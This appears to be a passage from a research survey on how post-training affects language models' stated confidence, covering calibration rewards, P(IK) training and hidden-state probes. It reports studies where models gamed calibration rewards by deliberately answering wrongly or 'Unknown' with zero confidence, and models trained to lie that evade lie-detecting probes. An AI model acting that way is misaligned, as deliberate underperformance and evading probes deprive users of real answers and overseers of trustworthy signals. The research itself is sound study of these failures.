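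A DPO variant, which adds the PPO-M comparisons to the usual DPO loss, did better. The researchers applied it to a Mistral model already trained with DPO. When the model answered directly, its average AUROC over the six datasets rose from 0.553 to 0.609, while a control model given ordinary DPO on the same data didn't improve. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051, but the control reached 0.116, so about half of the fall came from the additional training. The model may already have held information about its answers that its stated confidence didn't reflect, or the additional comparisons may have taught it which kinds of answer are usually good.

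AUROC dropped from 0.589 to 0.511 when biased rewards were combined with confidence requests. This doesn't establish an internal change, because a model that almost always writes 10 can't rank its answers by stated confidence, whatever its hidden states contain. Leng and colleagues didn't train probes or measure answer probabilities, so their experiment can't show whether PPO damaged any information. It does show that rewards can move stated confidence largely on its own. The no-single-quantity view also predicts this, since it treats stated confidence as a separate signal with its own causes.

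### Grading that never pays for "I don't know"

Models can also learn to sound too confident from tests that don't use a reward model. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading applies to most benchmarks, which, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount, score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others right. If one answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60, while the second ranks higher with an average of 64 correct answers and 36 errors.

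Kalai and colleagues propose that a confident error should cost more than an admission of ignorance. If a right answer earns 1, an error costs $c$ and "I don't know" earns 0, answering pays only when $p - (1-p)c$ is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for an error is $c = 1$, as in the capitals game, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if $c = 3$, when it is more than 75% sure. In the example, a penalty of 1 per error would reduce the guessing model's score to 28 and leave the other model's at 60.

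A program that checks only the final answer gives "I'm not sure, but I think it's 42" the same score as "42". Such grading discourages a model from declining to answer, but it doesn't directly affect how confident the answer sounds. A reward model that penalizes hedging also affects the wording. Training a model with both encourages it to guess and to present the guess as fact.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they may have missed isolated cases. They want leaderboards to show a calibration score beside accuracy. Readers could then see the guessing model's errors, but it would still rank first on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues' change to the scoring would instead rank the model that doesn't guess higher.

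## Training models to report their own accuracy

Leng and colleagues' fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C, tied stated confidence to what raters prefer. Other researchers tie it to correctness by training a model on its own graded answers. This usually makes the model's reports more accurate, and it may also show whether the model already had information about its own accuracy. If a little training on one kind of question produces accurate reports on very different kinds, the model probably had that information already and only had to learn to report it. If the reports are accurate only on the kind of question used in training, the model may just have learned which of those questions are hard.

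This inference can fail in both directions. Some signs of difficulty, such as long numbers and obscure names, occur in many kinds of question. A model that learned to lower its confidence in response to them would do fairly well on new questions without using any information about its own knowledge. A model may also rank its answers well on new questions while its confidence is too high or too low overall. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it is a better test of transfer than ECE.

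### Arithmetic and trivia

In an early attempt, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, using its measured accuracy as the target (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022). Arithmetic answers are easy to check, but the difficulty of a problem is also easy to see. A model that has learned it usually gets three-digit multiplication wrong can state a suitably low confidence without examining its answer.

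In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues trained base models to estimate, before attempting a question, the probability that they could answer it. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each TriviaQA question, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown to the training set, so a prediction of two thirds gave the lowest log loss for that question. They fine-tuned the whole model together with an added output that gives P(IK) at the last token of the question.

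They then tested the 52-billion-parameter model on other tasks, including Lambada, in which the model must supply the missing last word of a passage. For comparison, they trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and short Python programs. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
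|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia was even better at ranking arithmetic problems than at ranking trivia questions, perhaps because the difficulty of arithmetic is easy to see. On Lambada and GSM8K, its ranking was only moderately better than chance. Its level of confidence transferred worse than its ranking. On Lambada it gave nearly every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

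Training on four tasks raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, even though GSM8K was not one of them. More varied training may have helped the model find a general signal of its own knowledge, or it may have taught the model more signs that a question is difficult. The results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

A better test is to change the information available to the model while keeping the question the same. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The P(IK) training used trivia questions without articles, so the model can't have learned this response from the training labels.

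Hints for GSM8K problems had a similar effect. P(IK) rose as the prompt included more of a correct hint, rose less with hints that led to a wrong answer, and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem, so extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. These results favour retrieval of existing information over a learned list of hard topics, though the wrong hints still raised P(IK) somewhat.

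### A model's own knowledge and another's

P(IK) might still measure how hard a question is for language models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on different pretraining data. They looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B.

Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model therefore gave higher scores, on average, to the questions it could answer itself, a pattern that the questions' general difficulty can't explain. But the differences were only about six percentage points, even though the researchers picked questions on which the two models' knowledge differed.

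In a second experiment, two models, A and B, were each trained to predict both their own results and the other's. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own results better than the other model does. B predicted its own results better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's results equally well (0.863).

This favours new learning, since a different model could learn to predict A's successes just as well as A could. Most of what P(IK) captures must be something the two models share. That could be the general difficulty of the questions, but it could also be knowledge. If A and B mostly know the same facts, B's information about what it knows will also be a good guide to what A knows. Two models with much less knowledge in common would make a better test.

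### A reward for accurate confidence

P(IK) comes from an added output, and users never see it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to write an accurate confidence after each answer. Their reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

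$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For a given answer, $p$ is fixed, so the best report is $q = p$, the answer's chance of being right. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if the model states 80%, 0.60 if it states 100% and 0.55 if it states 50%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

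The derivation treats $p$ as the share of correct answers among cases that the model can't tell apart. A model that can't tell any of its answers apart maximizes its expected reward by always stating its overall accuracy, as Model A does after remapping. So the reward by itself guarantees calibration at the optimum but doesn't guarantee any particular AUROC.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one of the two passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy by rewarding only correctness. They recorded that copy's stated confidence and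 answer probability, and trained a separate language model to classify its answers as right or wrong.

| Reading | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
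| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with squared error, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and brought ECE on HotpotQA close to zero. On the other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, ECE was still 0.21, but AUROC was almost the same as on HotpotQA (0.68 compared with 0.69). The steady AUROC is the paper's strongest evidence for retrieval, because a model that had only learned to notice missing passages would have lost most of its advantage on questions that don't come with such passages.

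The separate classifier started from the same base model and learned from labels of right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, yet its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58. Labels alone therefore don't explain the transfer. Damani and colleagues suggest that using one model to answer and to report confidence helps, because its reports can draw on the representations it used to find the answer.

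The stated confidence of the model trained on correctness alone was no better than chance, but on HotpotQA its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than any stated confidence in the table. Much of the information about whether its answers were correct was therefore present in its outputs without any calibration training. The base model's stated confidence was also poor, so reinforcement learning can't be the original cause.

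The mathematics results give weaker support for retrieval. After the model was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects. The separate classifier's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55. In another variant, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The analyses contained no confidence scores, but the AUROC of stated confidence after reinforcement learning rose to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on other subjects. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the model already had information about the quality of its solutions but had been poor at examining them. However, its accuracy on the other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

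In the main training, though, the HotpotQA model received about 640,000 graded responses, 32 for each of 20,000 questions. That is enough to learn a good deal about which answers tend to be wrong, so the case for retrieval depends on the transfer, not on how quickly the model learned.

### Rewards that a model can game

Without the term for correctness, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is $-p(1-p)$. A model that honestly reports 60% confidence then earns −0.24 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence earns zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

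Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always stop a model from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose. If the squared error of the stated confidence $q$ has weight $k$, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $p - kp(1-p)$. With $k = 2$ this is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever the model is less than 50% sure. The model then does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0. A logarithmic penalty, with a reward of $1 + \ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, raises that threshold to about 65%.

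Tan and colleagues found such behaviour in a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random, which makes questions harder when the removed passages are relevant.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
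| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the squared-error penalty reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. A model needs some estimate of its chances to give up selectively, so this failure is evidence of discrimination, although part of the estimate could come from detecting that passages are missing. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same two rewards led the model to give up on almost every problem.

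Even a reward that is highest for an accurate report can bias a model that doesn't quite reach the optimum. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table below shows the average reward lost by stating 90% or 50% instead of 70%, under three of Tan and colleagues' rewards.

| Reward | Loss for stating 90% | Loss for stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.040 | 0.040 |
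| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| "Brier-log Hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The hybrid gives a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so it penalizes overconfidence almost three times as heavily as underconfidence in this example. In experiments with three small models, rewards more lenient towards overconfidence generally produced more confident models. Rewarding correctness alone, which gives a model no reason to correct its initial confidence, produced the most overconfident models.

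In theory, a model can't gain from wrong answers under the hybrid reward. But on DeepMath-103K, training with this reward lowered accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy problems and from 42% to 29% on hard ones. The proof describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

### What changes inside the model

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* uses the same reward as Damani and colleagues in different notation: $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. Its main experiments train an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters. In one evaluation, the model's average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40%, close to its accuracy of 36%, and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Its confidence on each question also became more informative, as the correlation with its success rate over repeated attempts rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

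The published averages for right and wrong answers imply that the trained model stated about 48% confidence on TriviaQA, where it got 68% right, and about 44% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it got 28% right. It had clearly not learned how hard each dataset was, but within both datasets it was much more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones (55% against 33%, and 70% against 34%). A model that had only learned which kinds of question are hard should show roughly the opposite pattern, with confidence that follows the difficulty of the dataset but differs little between right and wrong answers within it. These results therefore favour retrieval, at least over the crudest form of new learning.

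The researchers also compared the model's next-token distributions at each position before and after training. The distributions changed mostly at the confidence digit, and little in the reasoning or the fixed wording around the digit. In the original model, the late layers pointed to high confidence for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they pointed to low confidence for many wrong answers.

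The geometry of the hidden states at the confidence digit stayed nearly the same, as the output-only view predicts. The researchers also trained a second model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. Its weights changed by similar amounts and in similar places to the first model's, but its late-layer geometry diverged from the original. The measure can therefore detect a difference, which makes the first model's result meaningful. Learning to report a number at the end seems to have required less reorganisation than learning to interrupt the reasoning.

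Similar geometry doesn't prove that the information was there from the start. The measure compares the overall arrangement of hidden states, so it can miss a new signal that takes up only a small part of them. The researchers also applied it only at the position where the model writes its confidence. Replacing the hidden state there hardly changed the output, while replacing one at a random point in the reasoning usually had a larger effect. Some of what the model learned may therefore lie in how it processes the reasoning.

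The paper also argues theoretically that a training step, treated as an exponential tilt by reward, can only shift probability among responses that the model could already produce. This is true but proves very little, because a language model gives some probability to every possible response. Even an untrained network could have written "30%" after a wrong answer. The argument doesn't establish that the model was already more likely to write "30%" after a wrong answer than after a right one.

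### When a model never tries low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward reports that the model makes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses to each mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

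Training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model shifted its reported confidence among a few common values until the average roughly matched its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They explain this with the gradient of the expected reward. Suppose the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, which it computes from a logit $\eta_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that value and $J$ is the average over all values, then

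$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training gives only a small update to a confidence value that the model rarely states, even if that value would be much better. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence 99 times in 100 and 40% once. The gradient favouring 40% is about 0.0025. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.0625, or 25 times as large. Sampling slows learning further, because a value with a 1% chance of being stated is absent from about 72% of batches of 32 responses.

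So a failure to raise AUROC doesn't show that a model lacks information about its answers. During training, it may never have produced the reports that would reveal that information. Damani and colleagues did raise AUROC, but they started from a base model, and post-training might have narrowed the range of confidence in the models of Wang and colleagues. Tuned models can still improve, though. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* started from a tuned model with very high confidence, and its reports became more informative. The trained model still used few values, and in a test on 500 questions it never stated a confidence from 30% up to 50%.

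Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 is still 0.6. They balance the examples so that every target value appears equally often, and they train on the reasoning of right responses only, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

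Supervised training can teach confidence values that a model rarely states, because log loss produces the strongest updates when the model gives the target little probability. Wang and colleagues report that this stage improved both calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gain could come from wider exploration, which would favour retrieval, or from the information in the targets about which responses were right. A control with equally varied targets that carry no information about correctness would help separate these explanations.

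### Correctness or the model's own probabilities as the target

*ConfTuner* (2025) relies on supervised training alone. According to Tan and colleagues, its objective is a version of the Brier score for a fixed list of confidence values. A loss of this type can average the squared error over all the values the model might state:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \pi_k\,(c_k - z)^2$$

The objective's expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the listed value closest to $p$. The calculation covers every value on the list, so it doesn't depend on which one the model samples. But in this form the gradient still contains the factor $\pi_k$, so a model that almost never says 40% would still be slow to learn to say it. Tan and colleagues note that this objective doesn't train the model to answer correctly, so it also doesn't reward deliberate mistakes.

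All these methods need labels showing which answers are right. Direct Confidence Alignment, a method from December 2025, instead trains stated confidence to match the model's own token probabilities. Without correctness labels, this training can't teach the model anything new about its errors. If stated confidence then separates right answers from wrong ones better, the extra information must already have been in the token probabilities.

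The drawback is that stated confidence trained to match answer probability also reproduces its errors. In Tran's Qwen model, answer probability ranked answers much better than stated confidence did and had less than half its ECE, so a perfect match would bring both gains but no more. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a match would have been almost useless. The answer probability of the model trained to answer correctly had an AUROC of only 0.52, because such a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning and then writes it with near certainty. Training stated confidence to predict correctness reached 0.67 on the same problems, so either the model had information that its answer probabilities didn't contain, or it learned some from the labels.

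Experiments with either kind of target have not yet shown what post-training does to this information. Damani and colleagues trained a base model, while *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* used a tuned model and different data. Someone could train a base model and its tuned version on the same few hundred graded answers to one kind of question, then compare the AUROC of their reports on other kinds. If the tuned model learned to report just as well, that would support the output-only view much more directly than another low ECE would.

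## Reading uncertainty from hidden states

Training a model to report its own accuracy changes the model, so good reports afterwards may reflect something it learned during that training. A probe does not change the model's weights, whereas Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model for P(IK). If preference training changes only a model's outputs, a probe should separate right answers from wrong ones as well in the tuned model as in its base model.

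### Building a probe

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) probed the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. These included TriviaQA, mathematics problems, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and sentences in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. Most datasets had 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing.

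They first let the model answer each question freely and labelled the answer right or wrong, usually by checking whether it contained the reference answer. They then picked a token and a layer and recorded the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ there, which in models of this size is a vector of about 4,000 numbers. The probe computes $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b)$, as described earlier, and fitting it means finding the weights and offset that minimize

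$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \bigl[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the last term keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't memorize its training answers. The researchers trained a probe on each layer, kept the layer that did best on a separate set of answers, and measured AUROC on the test questions.

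How well a probe predicts whether an answer is correct depends a lot on which token's hidden state it reads. On TriviaQA, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the reply, and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. So the hidden states predict fairly well whether the model will be right before it has written anything.

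### Early probes and their critics

Azaria and Mitchell published an early probe of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they gave a model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and trained a small neural network on the activations at an internal layer. The model hadn't written these statements, so the probe tested whether the model represents the truth of what it reads, which is related to but different from its confidence in its own answers.

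In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes failed in basic ways on new data, for example when statements contained a negation. They also argued on conceptual grounds that a probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones, which may not be truth. True statements are also more widely believed and more often written down, so a probe that detected either property would look like a truth detector on most test sets.

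Later work has answered the point about negation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on six base models and their post-trained versions. In every model, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with and without negation. The conceptual problem is harder to solve. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of their responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they apparently believed. Probes did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie, and Cooney concludes that current detectors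 can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

These studies are about detecting lies, which is harder than flagging doubtful answers. A feature that only correlates with correctness is enough to decide which answers a person should check. But finding out whether post-training damaged a model's information about its uncertainty requires knowing what the probe detects.

### Difficulty of the question

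The most obvious alternative explanation is that the probe detects how hard a question is. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trains probes on the question alone, before the model has answered. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does the same for programming tasks, and its probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting length, the researchers also subtracted the part of each hidden-state value that length predicts. This removes one known sign of difficulty, but there may be many others.

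A better control compares right and wrong answers to the same question. *LUMOS* (2026) trains its probe on exactly one right and one wrong answer per question, so that nothing about the question can predict the label. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from reasoning models and measured how well a probe ranked the right ones above the wrong ones within a question. The probe scored well above chance, but below its ordinary AUROC on every dataset, and the share of samples giving the same answer ranked them about as well as the probe did. Most of the probe's success therefore came from telling easy questions from hard ones.

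Orgad and colleagues got a more encouraging result on TriviaQA. They sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used the probe to choose one. The chosen answer was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the most common answer and 64% for a random sample. The probe helped most on questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. On these, it chose the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random sample. For example, when asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe chose Blaenavon, the correct answer. Choosing the most common answer would have given Caerleon, and a measure of the question's difficulty could not have distinguished between the two answers.

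Difficulty is also a legitimate source of uncertainty if the question is difficult for this particular model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) checks this much as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK), by testing whether a probe on another model's hidden states predicts the first model's mistakes just as well. It also separately examines questions on which two models disagree. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the result is true, in which case a strong but mistaken association would look much like a fact.

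### What the labels add

A temperature is one number, but a probe on a vector of 4,000 values has 4,000 weights, so it can learn far more from its labels. One thing it always learns is the model's overall accuracy. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

On the training answers, the probe's average confidence therefore equals the model's accuracy, whatever the hidden states contain. This makes a low ECE on similar questions weak evidence that the model has a well-calibrated internal confidence. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because the offset doesn't affect the ranking.

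*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with stated confidence on the same 3,020 forecasts from one model. Their AUROCs were nearly equal (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and that of stated confidence was 0.093. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The paper concludes that the hidden states contain a calibrated confidence that the model distorts when stating it. But since the two rank forecasts equally well, remapping the stated numbers using the probe's training labels might have reduced the ECE just as much. The results on other news sources support the paper's conclusion better. On one of them, the probe's ECE was 0.064 and that of stated confidence was 0.178. On another, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587.

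A probe's calibration can worsen when the questions change. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), two probes had Brier scores of 0.219 and 0.265 on their first test, but 0.312 and 0.396 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The model got 55.1% of the GPQA questions right, so both probes did worse than a constant confidence of 55.1%, which would have scored 0.247.

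Another approach is to train the probe without telling it which answers are right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) starts from semantic entropy, which is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping them by meaning:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Ten samples that all agree have an entropy of 0, and ten that split evenly between two answers have an entropy of 0.69. The probe learns to predict this from a single hidden state, so it needs no repeated sampling once it is trained. Such probes carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, although sampling, at about ten times the cost, still did better. Because the labels come from the model's own samples, they can't add outside knowledge of which answers are right. The drawback is that a model that repeats the same misconception every time has an entropy of zero.

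*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) argues for the opposite approach in its title. A good confidence score is equally useful in practice whether it comes from the model or from the teaching, but the source matters a lot here because information that came from the labels isn't evidence of what post-training left intact.

### Probes on new tasks

If a model had one general signal of its own correctness, a probe trained to detect it on one task should also work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this on every pairing of their ten datasets. Most probes did better than chance on the new dataset, but they rarely beat a score computed from the output logits, which needs no training. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific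 ways of representing truth. This fits the view that no single internal quantity tracks correctness, but the probes may also have learned task-specific clues and missed a general signal.

More recent tests also found poor transfer. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a linear probe trained on 64 examples about people's lives had an AUROC of 0.648 on similar examples and an average of 0.581 on other kinds of examples. *DUD* (2026) reports that Azaria and Mitchell's method and semantic entropy probes often had AUROCs below 0.6 on datasets they weren't trained on. Its own probe, which reads how the hidden states change as the model processes text, was trained on TriviaQA and still had an AUROC of 0.868 on a reading comprehension test. Poor transfer may therefore be due as much to a probe's design as to the model.

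The wording of the prompt can change the direction a probe learns. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on prompts that asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the two sets of probes pointed in almost perpendicular directions. So if a probe trained on a base model fails on the tuned version, the cause may be a new chat template rather than a change in the underlying information.

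### The same probe before and after tuning

When researchers train the same kind of probe on a base model and on its tuned version, both probes benefit from labels and can exploit the difficulty of the questions. The difference between their scores is therefore better evidence about post-training than either score alone. Orgad and colleagues report results that allow this comparison, though they don't discuss it at length. In the table, answer probability means the probability of the least likely token in the answer, and the figures for all ten datasets are simple averages of the published AUROCs.

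| AUROC, base → instruct | Probe | Answer probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, ten datasets | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, ten datasets | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.60 |

The TriviaQA results for Mistral are very close to what the output-only view predicts. In the base model, the answer probability ranked answers as well as the probe did. After tuning, it did much worse, while the probe did just as well and accuracy stayed at 63%. The gap between hidden states and output on these questions seems to have opened in post-training. But post-training can't be the only source of such gaps, because on mathematics base Mistral's probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 and its answer probability only 0.84. P(True) improved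 with tuning, so post-training made one output reading worse and another better, as the no-single-quantity view predicts.

At the answer token, the probe's AUROC fell on one of the ten datasets for Mistral and on four for Llama, never by more than 0.04. At the last token of the reply, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell much further, from 0.83 in base Mistral to 0.71 in the instruct model. This larger drop does not mean the instruct model had lost the information, because the probe could still recover it at the answer token.

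This comparison has some weaknesses. Each model is judged on its own answers, and the researchers gave base and instruct models different prompts, so the tuned models' mistakes may simply be easier to spot. They also didn't measure stated confidence. And a higher AUROC after tuning doesn't always mean the model has better information. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on wrong answers raised the AUROC of probes for dishonesty by 0.16 to 0.28 in five models, and warns that the probes may partly be detecting traces of the fine-tuning.

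Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied a base model's probe, unchanged, to its tuned versions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. The probe's direction was the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones, and they tested it each time on a dataset they had left out when computing it.

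| Average accuracy over six datasets | Probe from the same model | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 89.5% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the tuned models as their own probes did, with differences of less than four percentage points on every dataset. Post-training therefore left this direction in place, but the test uses simple statements that the models did not write. Post-training could preserve how a model represents the truth of "The city of Paris is in France" and still disrupt its internal signal of confidence in its own answer to a hard question.

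Du and colleagues also tested whether post-training makes models overconfident by changing their entropy neurons. These neurons in the last layer act like a built-in temperature, making the output distribution flatter or sharper with little effect on the order of the tokens. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

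Two studies compare stages of training using OLMo, a family of open models with a published checkpoint after each stage. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that a probe for truth made fewer errors on the supervised, DPO and final versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, however many labels it was trained on. This held for both the 7B model and the 32B model, whose final version is a reasoning model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed OLMo-2-7B for information that the model had to recall from its prompt. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning, then hardly changed with DPO and reinforcement learning. Neither study found that preference training made information in the hidden states harder to read, but they did not train probes to predict whether the model's own answers were right.

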